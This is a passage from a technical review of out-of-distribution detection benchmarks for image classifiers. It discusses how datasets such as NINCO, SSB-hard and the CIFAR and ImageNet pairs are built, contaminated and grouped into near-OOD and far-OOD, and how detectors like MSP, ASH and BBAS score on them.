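Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a clean and difficult OOD dataset requires manual checking. A program that could filter the images reliably would already have solved the problem that the dataset is meant to pose. NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects", and they built it in three steps:

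1. They chose candidate classes that were varied, difficult and absent from ImageNet-1K. Of the final 64 classes, 35 came from Species, seven from a collection of food photographs, and the rest from six other kinds of source, including photographs of nursing-home equipment and new downloads from the web.
2. They checked each class against WordNet definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia, and rejected it if it fitted any of an ID class's keywords. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan, for instance, because ImageNet-1K's class lists "orangutan" as a keyword, even though it also lists the scientific name of the Bornean species alone.
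3. They inspected every image themselves. They removed any image with a visible or possible ID object, even a partly hidden one, and any image that did not show the OOD object, such as a photograph of animal tracks. To help them remember all 1,000 ID classes, they displayed a ViT's five most likely classes beside each image.

The finished dataset has 5,879 images in 64 classes. A pickup truck would probably count as ID for CIFAR-10 under the rule in the second step, because it fits the ordinary meaning of "truck".

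Class sizes range from 31 to 176 images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend calculating the FPR for each class and averaging the results. They also recommend reporting each class's FPR, because an average can hide classes on which a detector fails almost completely. Their best detector, Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained ViT, accepted 27.5% of OOD images on average, but 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts. The network often mistook fur seals for sea lions, and doughnuts for bagels.

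The images contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions, so the two can count as separate classes. A ViT trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of the fur seals correctly and called only 6% sea lions.

Careful checking doesn't make NINCO a representative sample of unfamiliar objects, and Bitterwolf and colleagues chose difficult classes on purpose.

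OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO in its near-OOD group for ImageNet, but averages the results with those on SSB-hard. At the audit's rate of 41.6%, about 20,000 of the 49,000 SSB-hard images would show ID objects. If these images scored like ID test images, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 79% on SSB-hard and 90% on the near-OOD group. The far-OOD limit is about 95%, so contamination could add up to about five points to the gap between the groups. ASH's gap is 17.6 points, so most of it must have another cause.

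The same groups were still being used in 2026. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) test their detector on them in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so their ImageNet results may be distorted in the same way.

### Repairs to the CIFAR pairs

Tiny ImageNet and Places365 also contain images that overlap with CIFAR's classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 for OpenOOD v1.5, following a 2021 paper by Yang and others on semantically coherent OOD detection. They don't mention removing any from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for the tests that pair the two.

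The repair to Tiny ImageNet is large enough to affect results. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images, and 1,203 would be about 12% of a set that size. With c = 0.12, a true AUROC of 95% becomes 89.6%. The repair alone could therefore raise a detector's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet by about five points, so results from before and after it are not directly comparable.

### Overlap between training, tuning and test data

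A different problem arises when a detector uses OOD images before the test, whether for tuning, as with ODIN, or for training. Outlier exposure, for instance, teaches the classifier to recognize OOD data from examples. If these images come from the test classes, the detector has already had help with the inputs that are supposed to be unfamiliar. (Pretrained models raise a similar concern, because their original training data may include the OOD classes.)

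Leakage occurs when OOD training classes overlap with OOD test classes. It can make a score too high, whereas contamination usually makes it too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD had this overlap. The detector could learn what the test classes looked like, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

Version 1.5 requires the OOD data for training, tuning and testing to have no classes in common. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues built a training set called TIN-597 from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR's, which left 597. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K as the OOD training data. They provide no OOD training set for ImageNet-1K, partly because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test data.

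Separate classes can still be very similar. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet is one of the two near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure, using TIN-597 as its OOD training data, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.3% for MSP. This was the best result of any method tested. Its far-OOD AUROC was 81.4%, lower than that of several methods that used no OOD training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the similarity between the training images and Tiny ImageNet. Users who can't collect examples similar to the unfamiliar inputs in their deployment should not expect the same gain.

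Contamination can also reintroduce leakage. SSB-hard is supposed to contain no ImageNet-1K classes, but the audit found objects from them in 41.6% of its images. For an ImageNet-200 classifier, most of those objects probably belong to the other 800 classes and are correctly labelled OOD. But if a detector was trained with those 800 classes as outliers, part of its score on SSB-hard may come from recognizing classes it saw in training.

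## What makes an OOD dataset near or far?

OpenOOD v1.5 puts SSB-hard in its near-OOD group for ImageNet because detectors do badly on it, but it puts CIFAR-100 in its near-OOD group for CIFAR-10 because both datasets contain pictures of objects. A dataset can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

The general idea is less controversial. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) call OOD data near if it is meaningfully similar to the ID data and far if the two are unrelated. A system that detects diseases, for example, will often see patients with unusual combinations of conditions, which are near-OOD. It will more rarely receive the output of a completely broken sensor, which is far-OOD. Few people would dispute these examples, but researchers use at least seven rules to decide what counts as similar. (Some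 also add further groups, such as "adjacent" and "extreme" OOD.)

### Type of shift

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues classify datasets as near-OOD if they have only semantic shift, and far-OOD if they also have obvious covariate shift. For MNIST, the near-OOD datasets are notMNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), because both have a similar background style to MNIST. The far-OOD datasets are CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Textures and Places365.

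Under this rule, a picture of a shirt is near-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits, although shirts have nothing to do with digits. The rule depends only on whether the class is new and whether the style has changed. The same clothing pictures are far-OOD when the ID dataset is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, because CIFAR consists of colour photographs. Whether a dataset is near or far therefore depends on the ID dataset it is paired with.

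The rule keeps the style the same so that a detector can't succeed by noticing a change in it. But the boundary between near and far depends on what someone considers an obvious change, and new classes always change the images somewhat. A shirt fills much more of the frame than a pen stroke, so a detector that measured only average brightness could probably separate many FashionMNIST images from digits.

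### Content and image statistics

For the CIFAR tests in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues describe CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD because their images show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, as CIFAR-10 images do. The far-OOD datasets show digits, textures or scenes, which differ from CIFAR images in both meaning and low-level statistics, such as the distribution of colours and the amount of fine detail.

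This gives the same CIFAR groups as the rule based on type of shift, except that SVHN replaces FashionMNIST in the far-OOD group. The two rules give similar groups because the far-OOD datasets differ from CIFAR in both subject and style.

The two criteria conflict when a dataset differs from the ID dataset in only meaning or only style. FashionMNIST is far from MNIST in meaning but close to it in style, so a rule that combines the criteria doesn't clearly classify it as near or far. Version 1.5 avoids this problem because it doesn't use MNIST as an ID dataset.

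Containing objects is also a broad similarity. CIFAR-10 has only animals and vehicles. A forest scene from Places365 is far-OOD and a bottle is near-OOD, even though the forest may have more in common with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer than the bottle has with anything in CIFAR-10.

### Measured difficulty

Sorting by content is harder for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any new subject is related to one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the OOD datasets by how well detectors performed on them, labeling the difficult ones near-OOD and the easy ones far-OOD. They treat "near-OOD" and "hard-OOD" as equivalent.

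Under this rule, near-OOD detection is harder by definition. Suppose a detector has AUROCs of 72%, 78%, 86%, 89% and 94% on five datasets. If we call the two lowest near-OOD and the rest far-OOD, the near-OOD average is 75% and the far-OOD average is almost 90%. We would get the same gap of about 15 points if the two hardest datasets contained random noise and the other three contained unfamiliar breeds of dog. The gap can't be evidence that similar images are harder to detect, because the rule doesn't use similarity to form the groups.

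Zhang and colleagues note that the gap in their results is often large, and they conclude that the groups present distinct levels of difficulty for all detectors. This is reasonable, because sorting by average performance doesn't guarantee that every detector will have the same gap. A detector that played no part in the sorting could do better on the near-OOD group. If it does worse there too, the datasets are difficult for more than the original detectors, but this doesn't explain why they are difficult.

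One possible reason is contamination. By the earlier formula, a dataset as contaminated as SSB-hard would reduce a true AUROC of 95% to about 76%. It could then end up in the near-OOD group even if its clean images look nothing like ImageNet. (SSB-hard has a better claim to the label than this, since its creators chose classes close in meaning to ImageNet's.)

The order of difficulty also depends on the detector and the network. In Huang and Li's tests, MSP did best on iNaturalist and worst on Textures. By that measure, the close-ups of surface patterns in Textures would be nearer to ImageNet than the photographs of plants in iNaturalist, but OpenOOD v1.5 places both in the far-OOD group.

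### Classifier confusion

Winkens and colleagues wanted to measure the similarity of two datasets without using the score of the detector under test. Their measure, the confusion log probability (CLP), is based on how often classifiers mistake OOD images for ID classes even after learning both. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train several classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together.
2. Give them OOD test images and average the classifiers' predicted probabilities for each image.
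3. For each image, add up the average probabilities of all the ID classes.
4. Average these sums over the images and take the logarithm.

Let c_k(x) be the average probability that the classifiers assign to class k for image x, and let D_OOD be the set of OOD test images. Then:

CLP = log [ (1/|D_OOD|) Σ_{x ∈ D_OOD} Σ_{k ∈ Y_ID} c_k(x) ]

CLP is the log of the probability in square brackets, so it can't be above zero. Values close to zero mean the classifiers often confuse the two datasets, which makes the pair near-OOD, while large negative values mean they rarely do.

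Suppose the ID classes are "cat" and "dog", and the OOD classes are "leopard" and "orange". Two classifiers learn all four. For one leopard photo, the first classifier gives cat and dog a combined probability of 0.40 and the second gives them 0.20, for an average of 0.30. If two more leopard photos have averages of 0.10 and 0.05, the mean over the three photos is 0.15 and the CLP is ln 0.15, or about −1.9. If the mean for orange photos is 0.001, their CLP is about −6.9.

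Dividing pairs into near and far requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of −6.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0015, the leopards would be near-OOD and the oranges far-OOD. If the cut-off is written as 6.5, the score's sign has been reversed, and higher values mean farther.

The average can hide large differences between classes. If an OOD dataset has 100 equally large classes, of which 99 behave like the oranges and one behaves like the leopards, the mean probability is about 0.0025 and the CLP is −6.0. With a cut-off of −6.5, that one class would make the whole dataset near-OOD.

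Winkens and colleagues avoid this in one experiment by calculating CLP for each CIFAR-100 class separately, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. Leopards are at the near end of the scale because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees are at the far end because CIFAR-10 has nothing like them. CIFAR-100 is the standard near-OOD dataset for CIFAR-10, but by this measure it also contains far-OOD classes.

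"Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection" compared each class's confusion log probability (CLP) with how well a Mahalanobis-distance detector recognized that class as OOD. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to match altered versions of the same image and separate them from all other images, improved detection across the range of CLP, especially for near-OOD classes. CLP doesn't use the detector's results, so this finding isn't true by construction, unlike the gap between OpenOOD's ImageNet groups.

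CLP still depends on the classifiers used to calculate it. Better classifiers might reduce the mean probability for the same leopard photographs from 0.15 to 0.01, which would lower their CLP from −1.9 to −4.6. A fixed cut-off therefore means little unless everyone uses the same network architecture and training.

The CLP also depends on the number of ID classes. Suppose classifiers give every ID class a probability of 0.0001 for an OOD image. These probabilities add up to 0.001 with ten ID classes, for a CLP of −6.9, and to 0.1 with 1,000 ID classes, for a CLP of −2.3. A cut-off chosen for CIFAR-10 may therefore not work for ImageNet.

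### Distance between class labels

Class labels can be used to measure similarity without training a classifier. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea et al., 2024) does this with WordNet. It reverses the usual roles, using Places365 as the ID dataset and taking OOD images from ImageNet. A classifier trained on Places365 might label an ImageNet photograph of an alp as "mountain", or a mountain tent as "campsite". The usual benchmark would count both photographs as OOD because the class names differ, but a user would probably accept both answers.

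They matched the Places365 and ImageNet classes to WordNet concepts and averaged three measures of how close two concepts are. The simplest measure is the inverse of the shortest path between the concepts, so concepts two links apart score 1/2 and concepts ten links apart score 1/10. They used three thresholds to decide which ImageNet classes were similar enough to count as ID, and compared the results with simpler tests. OODL, one of the detectors in the table, is a separate classifier that learns what the network's internal features look like for ID images.

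| OOD data, with Places365 as ID | ImageNet classes counted as ID | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | 94.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet without the 32 shared classes | None | 64.4% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet, first threshold | 56 | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet, second threshold | 90 | 63.4% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, third threshold | 140 | 62.3% | 69.5% |

House numbers are much easier to detect than ImageNet objects, as expected. In the last three rows, the AUROC falls by about two points as the number of ImageNet classes counted as ID rises to 140. This is surprising because these are the classes closest to Places365, and counting them as ID should raise the AUROC if they caused many of the errors. One likely reason is that the reclassified images are still close-ups of objects rather than scenes, so they may not be close to the ID images even though their labels are close to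 the ID labels. A network trained on scenes may give them low confidence, which is a mistake once they count as ID.

WordNet distances also miss some relationships. A bed is a piece of furniture and a bedroom is a room, so they lie on different branches of the tree, but a photograph of one usually shows the other. Recalcati and colleagues found many links of this kind in the classifier's predictions. It often labelled land animals "veterinarian's office" and aquatic ones "underwater". Other links came from appearance alone, as when it labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes "bank vault", probably because of their round shapes.

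They also labelled the classes by hand and counted 356 ImageNet classes as ID because they matched a scene or showed objects typical of one. MSP's AUROC was higher on this version, at 69.6%, but the test also included images from SUN, so the labels may not be the only cause. Recalcati and colleagues warn that manual labels may reward a network for its own biases. For example, someone who accepts "veterinarian's office" as a reasonable label for any dog will not count that label as an error when the dog is in a garden.

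Despite these problems, distance between labels has an advantage over measured difficulty because researchers can sort the classes before testing any detector. They can then check whether related classes are harder to detect.

### Difficulty for a particular model

The rules so far assign a dataset, or at least a class, to the same group for every detector. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, instead create a separate set of difficulty levels for each combination of model and confidence score:

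1. They start with ImageNet-21K classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K, and remove classes that are broader or narrower versions of an ID class, duplicates of one, or part of the same object.
2. They take 200 images from each remaining class and reserve 50 of them for testing.
3. They run the model on the other 150 and calculate its average confidence. High average confidence means that the class is difficult for that model.
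4. They sort the classes by average confidence and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, moving one class along the list each time.
5. They select 11 of these groups, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10). Level 5 is the group of median difficulty.

They did this for 525 ImageNet classifiers with MSP as the confidence score. Across the models, most OOD classes appeared at every level from 0 to 10, so a class that is very easy for one model can be very hard for another. The viceroy butterfly was one exception. It closely resembles the monarch, an ID class, and differs from it by a black line across the hindwing. Every model classified more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

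If difficulty varies this much, a dataset's difficulty for one model may be a poor guide to its difficulty for others. ImageNet-O is an extreme case, because it contains images that a ResNet-50 failed to detect as OOD. Galil and colleagues found that all the other models they tested did better on it than ResNet-50, and many did quite well.

Separate levels test the two detectors on different images, which is the drawback Zhang and colleagues pointed out. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 60% at its own level 10, and detector B has 65% at its own. We can't conclude that B would do better on A's images, since B might find them even harder than A does. We can say that B does better on its hardest classes than A does on A's hardest classes. This may be useful to someone who cares about the worst cases, but it doesn't compare the detectors on the same images.

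Galil and colleagues created new levels for each of the other confidence scores they tested, arguing that reusing the groups made with MSP might give those scores an unfair advantage. A common set of images can be biased against whichever detector was used to choose it, but separate sets make it hard to compare detectors directly. Researchers can avoid both problems by selecting the images without a detector, which is how SSB-hard was built.

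Contamination may also affect the hardest levels, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in over a third of the images they checked from this benchmark. A good classifier tends to be confident on images that contain ID objects, so classes with many such images will probably rise towards level 10. Some of their apparent difficulty may then come from the classifier correctly recognising those objects.

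### New class or related class?

Mukhoti and colleagues complain that people use "near" and "far" to indicate difficulty without any measure of nearness that is independent of a model. They propose to consider two kinds of similarity separately. Perceptual similarity is how alike images look, and semantic similarity is how alike the things in them are. This gives four combinations:

| | Semantically similar to the ID data | Semantically dissimilar |
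|---|---|---|
| **Perceptually similar** | ID | Near-OOD |
| **Perceptually dissimilar** | Shifted | Far-OOD |

"Shifted" means covariate-shifted, as in drawings of ImageNet objects. The grid makes explicit that near-OOD data should look like the ID data but belong to new classes, which the first version of OpenOOD left partly implicit.

Mukhoti and colleagues call near-OOD data semantically dissimilar to the ID data, but other researchers call it semantically *similar*. For example, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, a survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), sorts datasets by semantic similarity to the ID data and labels the more similar ones near-OOD. The two usages don't necessarily conflict, because Mukhoti and colleagues mean that an image belongs to none of the ID classes, while Li and colleagues mean that its class is related to them. A leopard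 fits both descriptions for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because CIFAR-10 has no leopards but does have cats.

The grid doesn't distinguish between related and unrelated new classes. If photographs of leopards and oranges are equally close in style to CIFAR-10 images, both are near-OOD. Winkens and colleagues, by contrast, put them at opposite ends of the scale.

Mukhoti and colleagues based their generated OOD images on this grid. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. For near-OOD data, they added two goals to the usual training:

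- The images should look like the ID images. They measured this with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a pretrained network.
- The images should not belong to an ID class. They measured this by the disagreement between several classifiers trained on the ID data.

Disagreement here is not the same as uncertainty. Let H be the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. For T classifiers with predictions p₁ to p_T and average prediction p̄, the measure is:

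MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Suppose one classifier gives an image a 100% probability of being a cat and another gives it a 100% probability of being a dog. Their average prediction is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Each individual prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers had instead given 50% to each class, the entropy of the average prediction, H(p̄), and the average of the individual entropies would both be 0.69, so the disagreement would be zero.

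After training the GAN, Mukhoti and colleagues kept only images whose disagreement fell within a set range (0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10). They considered images below the range too likely to show an ID class and images above it too dissimilar. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the images they kept were slightly closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is, and much closer than SVHN is.

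They were also much harder to detect. The table gives AUROCs for two networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD data | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 56.4% | 62.7% |

The three ordinary datasets differ by at most two points for either network, but the generated images are about 18 to 25 points harder. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues used MSP on four vision transformers and obtained AUROCs of 83% to 91% on ImageNet-O and 75% to 83% on their generated images.

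The generated images less clearly belong to new classes. Those made from ImageNet contain patches of the original classes in an odd order, which makes them unrecognizable. One could call such an image a badly damaged picture of a dog rather than a picture of something else. The label-set definition doesn't settle this because the image has no true label. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that an OOD image with the right properties doesn't need to show a real object, and they point out that models rank similarly on generated and ordinary images.

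The measurements used for the generated images depend on models, even though the grid is defined without reference to one. LPIPS requires a pretrained network, and the disagreement measure requires a set of classifiers. A different set of classifiers might disagree about different images, so the method doesn't fully provide the model-independent measure that Mukhoti and colleagues found missing.

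### iNaturalist on both sides

Sources differ in how they group the iNaturalist plant photographs and OpenImage-O, but Textures is far-OOD in all three sources below.

| Source | Basis for the ImageNet groups | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (OpenOOD, first version) | Type of shift | Near | Near | Far |
| Zhang and colleagues (OpenOOD v1.5) | Measured difficulty | Far | Far | Far |
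| Li and colleagues (survey of CLIP-based detection) | Semantic similarity | Near | Near | Far |

In the first version of OpenOOD, the near-OOD datasets for ImageNet are only implied. Yang and colleagues list Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O as OOD datasets, then separately name Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD.

iNaturalist can be near-OOD or far-OOD, depending on the rule used. Its images are ordinary photographs of natural objects, like many in ImageNet, so there is no obvious change of style and a rule based on style makes them near-OOD. Detectors distinguish them from ImageNet images relatively easily, so a rule based on difficulty makes them far-OOD. A rule based on semantic similarity could reasonably give either answer, because plants are living things, like the many animals in ImageNet, but few ImageNet classes are plants.

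Li and colleagues may have based their survey's classification more on earlier lists than on a new comparison of meanings. Their six near-OOD datasets are the four from the first version of OpenOOD plus the two from version 1.5, SSB-hard and NINCO. Their three far-OOD examples are the same as in the first version. If they combined the two versions' near-OOD groups, they carried over iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from the first version, although version 1.5 had already moved both to far-OOD.

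Whether a dataset counts as near-OOD or far-OOD can change a published average considerably. A detector with AUROCs of 70% on SSB-hard, 80% on NINCO and 95% on iNaturalist would have a near-OOD average of 75% if iNaturalist is far-OOD, and almost 82% if it is near-OOD.

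## How much harder is near-OOD detection, and is it always harder?

Detectors usually score lower on near-OOD datasets than on far-OOD ones, but not always. The broadest evidence comes from OpenOOD v1.5, for which Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, they trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. On ImageNet-1K, they mostly used a single pretrained ResNet-50, which is a larger model. The near-OOD and far-OOD scores are each the average of the AUROCs on the datasets in that group, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one.

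MSP, the simplest detector, had these AUROCs:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Far minus near |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% | −2.5 points |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 90.1% | 6.8 points |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% | 85.2% | 9.2 points |

The largest gaps are on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by difficulty and labeled the harder ones near-OOD. They grouped the CIFAR datasets by content, so we can use only the first two rows to test whether similar content makes detection harder. The MSP results support this idea in one row and contradict it in the other.

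On CIFAR-10, 19 of the other 20 post-hoc detectors in the comparison do better on the far-OOD group than on the near-OOD group. The exception is RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of a network's features. On CIFAR-100, only 11 of the 20 do better on far-OOD. Many of these detectors are variants of one another, so the counts are weaker evidence than 20 independent tests would be.

The two ImageNet rows use the same OOD datasets, but MSP scores 7.3 points lower on near-OOD and 4.9 points lower on far-OOD with 1,000 ID classes than with 200. The larger number of classes is probably not the only cause. The networks also differ, and contamination affects ImageNet-1K more because more classes count as ID.

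### The reversal on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, nine post-hoc detectors score higher on near-OOD than on far-OOD detection. They include MSP, temperature scaling and the energy score. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before softmax. The energy score uses log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. The gap is 2.5 points for MSP, 2.2 for temperature scaling and 1.1 for the energy score. Four of the nine gaps are smaller than one point and may be chance, but MSP's is several times larger than the variation between training runs.

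*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenOOD results for each dataset separately. The table below gives the AUROCs of MSP, energy and KNN. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the most similar training images.

| OOD dataset, with CIFAR-100 as ID | MSP | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
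| CIFAR-10 (near) | 78.5% | 79.1% | 77.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 82.1% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| MNIST (far) | 76.1% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| SVHN (far) | 78.4% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Textures (far) | 77.3% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Places365 (far) | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| **Near-OOD average** | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| **Far-OOD average** | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

MNIST and Textures pull MSP's far-OOD average down the most. MSP is worse at distinguishing CIFAR-100's animals, plants and household objects from MNIST's handwritten digits than from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. But even without MNIST and Textures, MSP's far-OOD average would be about 1.5 points below its near-OOD average.

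Tiny ImageNet matters more, because MSP and energy both detect it more easily than any far-OOD dataset. Without it, MSP's reversal shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.7, and energy does better on far-OOD than on near-OOD. Tiny ImageNet may be easier to detect than CIFAR-10 because it doesn't share a source with CIFAR-100, so a detector can use differences in source as well as in class.

KNN does better on far-OOD datasets on average, but there are exceptions. It scores four points lower on Places365, a far-OOD dataset of scenes, than on Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD dataset of objects. A reader who saw only the two averages would wrongly conclude that KNN detects scenes more easily than unfamiliar objects.

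The reversal does not mean that the network responds to digits and textures as it does to familiar images. Yahiaoui and colleagues' own detector, Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), shows that other parts of the network can help. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the training images of each class into clusters with similar patterns of activation.
2. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature. These ranges form a "box".
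3. For a new image, count the features that fall outside each box belonging to the predicted class, and take the smallest count. A high count means that the image is probably OOD.

For CIFAR-100, BBAS scored 79.6% on near-OOD and 83.5% on far-OOD when it monitored only the network's last hidden layer. Adding features from three earlier stages raised the far-OOD score to 90.0% but lowered the near-OOD score to 77.1%. The network therefore holds a good deal of information about far-OOD images that MSP does not use. This information doesn't help with the near-OOD datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest the reason is that their small-scale details resemble those of CIFAR-100.

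Even without a detector, whether far-OOD images are more unusual than near-OOD images depends on what one measures. Park and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, which indicates how sharply a network's loss changes when its parameters change slightly. The trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, reflects the curvature averaged over all directions. For CIFAR-100, it was about 10,600 for ID images, 25,400 for near-OOD and 26,000 for far-OOD. The difference between the two OOD groups is smaller than the variation between runs, so by this measure they are about equally unusual. But the largest eigenvalue, which gives the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, was more than three times as high for far-OOD as for near-OOD.

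### Differences within a group

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, MSP has the same AUROC, 88.9%, on Tiny ImageNet (near-OOD) and Places365 (far-OOD). Most of the 2.7-point gap between the two groups comes from the far-OOD digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, where MSP scores 92.6% and 91.5%. Replacing them with more scene datasets would probably make the gap much smaller.

The differences can be far larger for other detectors. Gram compares the correlations between a network's features with those in the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, its AUROC is 95.6% on SVHN (street numbers) but 46.4% on Places365 (scenes), which is worse than chance. Its far-OOD average is 73.4%, which is a poor guide for a user who expects mainly one of these kinds of image.

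ImageNet-1K's near-OOD group contains only two datasets, and they give quite different results:

| OOD dataset, with ImageNet-1K as ID | MSP | ASH |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| NINCO (near) | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Textures (far) | 82.4% | 96.9% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 84.9% | 93.3% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 88.4% | 97.1% |

MSP's score on NINCO is much closer to its score on Textures than to its score on SSB-hard. If NINCO were the only near-OOD dataset, the gap between the near-OOD and far-OOD groups would fall from 9.2 points to 5.3.

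Contamination may explain why SSB-hard is harder than NINCO. If the contaminated images in SSB-hard score like ID test images, MSP's 72.1% on the whole dataset corresponds to about 88% on the clean images, well above its score on NINCO. The true figure is probably lower, because that assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Still, the low score on SSB-hard is not good evidence that its classes are especially hard to detect.

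The averages also don't show how much results vary between training runs of the same network. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the standard deviation of MSP's AUROC over the three runs is 1.9 points on MNIST but less than 0.1 on CIFAR-10. A small improvement on MNIST in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

### Has the gap narrowed?

On ImageNet-1K, ASH scores 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD. It closes 71% of the gap between MSP's far-OOD score and a perfect score, but only 9% of the same gap on near-OOD. Across their ImageNet-1K results, Zhang and colleagues found that methods that do better on one group tend to do better on the other, but near-OOD scores have risen more slowly.

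They suggest that progress on near-OOD detection may have been slow because it is harder and because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on datasets that OpenOOD now classes as far-OOD. The way OpenOOD formed the groups may also explain some of the slow progress. If the near-OOD group consists of the datasets on which existing detectors do badly, it will tend to include those on which newer detectors have improved least.

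Changing how the network is trained can improve near-OOD detection more than changing the detector can. Zhang and colleagues combined ASH with AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image. The combination scored 82.2% on near-OOD, 4.0 points higher than ASH alone, and 96.1% on far-OOD, only 0.3 points higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on accidental details that unfamiliar images may share.

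These results date from 2023. The table compares MSP with a 2026 version of BBAS that averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the classifier's predicted probabilities. Both use the same networks, trained only on the ID dataset. (Outlier exposure and models pretrained on larger collections belong in a separate comparison, because they learn from other images too.)

| ID dataset | BBAS near-OOD | Change from MSP | BBAS far-OOD | Change from MSP |
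|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | +2.7 | 94.5% | +3.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0% | −0.3 | 88.7% | +10.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.6% | +0.2 | 94.8% | +4.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | 78.6% | +2.6 | 95.1% | +9.9 |

BBAS improves far-OOD detection more than near-OOD detection on all four ID datasets. On CIFAR-100, it removes MSP's reversal entirely by raising the far-OOD score. The CIFAR results may not transfer well, because Yahiaoui and colleagues compared possible settings on the same OOD groups they use for the final test.

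Other detectors do better on some of these tests. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE, which builds on ASH by rescaling activations, scored 81.4% on near-OOD and 96.5% on far-OOD in Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison. On CIFAR-10, BBAS is behind LogitNorm, which stops the overall size of the logits from growing during training. LogitNorm scored 92.3% on near-OOD and 96.7% on far-OOD in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results.

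BBAS has the highest near-OOD score for ImageNet-1K among these results, at 83.0%, and scored 93.0% on far-OOD. It used a different network, a small transformer called Swin-T. The ten-point gap is much smaller than ASH's 17.6 points on a ResNet-50, partly because the far-OOD score is lower. But MSP on the same Swin-T has a gap of 9.6 points, so BBAS improved on both of MSP's scores without narrowing the gap.

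Two other recent papers also test classifiers trained only on ID data. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) observe that a classifier tends to rank the classes after its first choice in a typical order. They train a network to reproduce this order and treat departures from it as a sign of OOD data. When they compare their method with 34 existing ones on CIFAR and ImageNet-200, it comes second on near-OOD and third on far-OOD. They trained their CIFAR networks for 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so any advantage over the 2023 scores may partly come from longer training.

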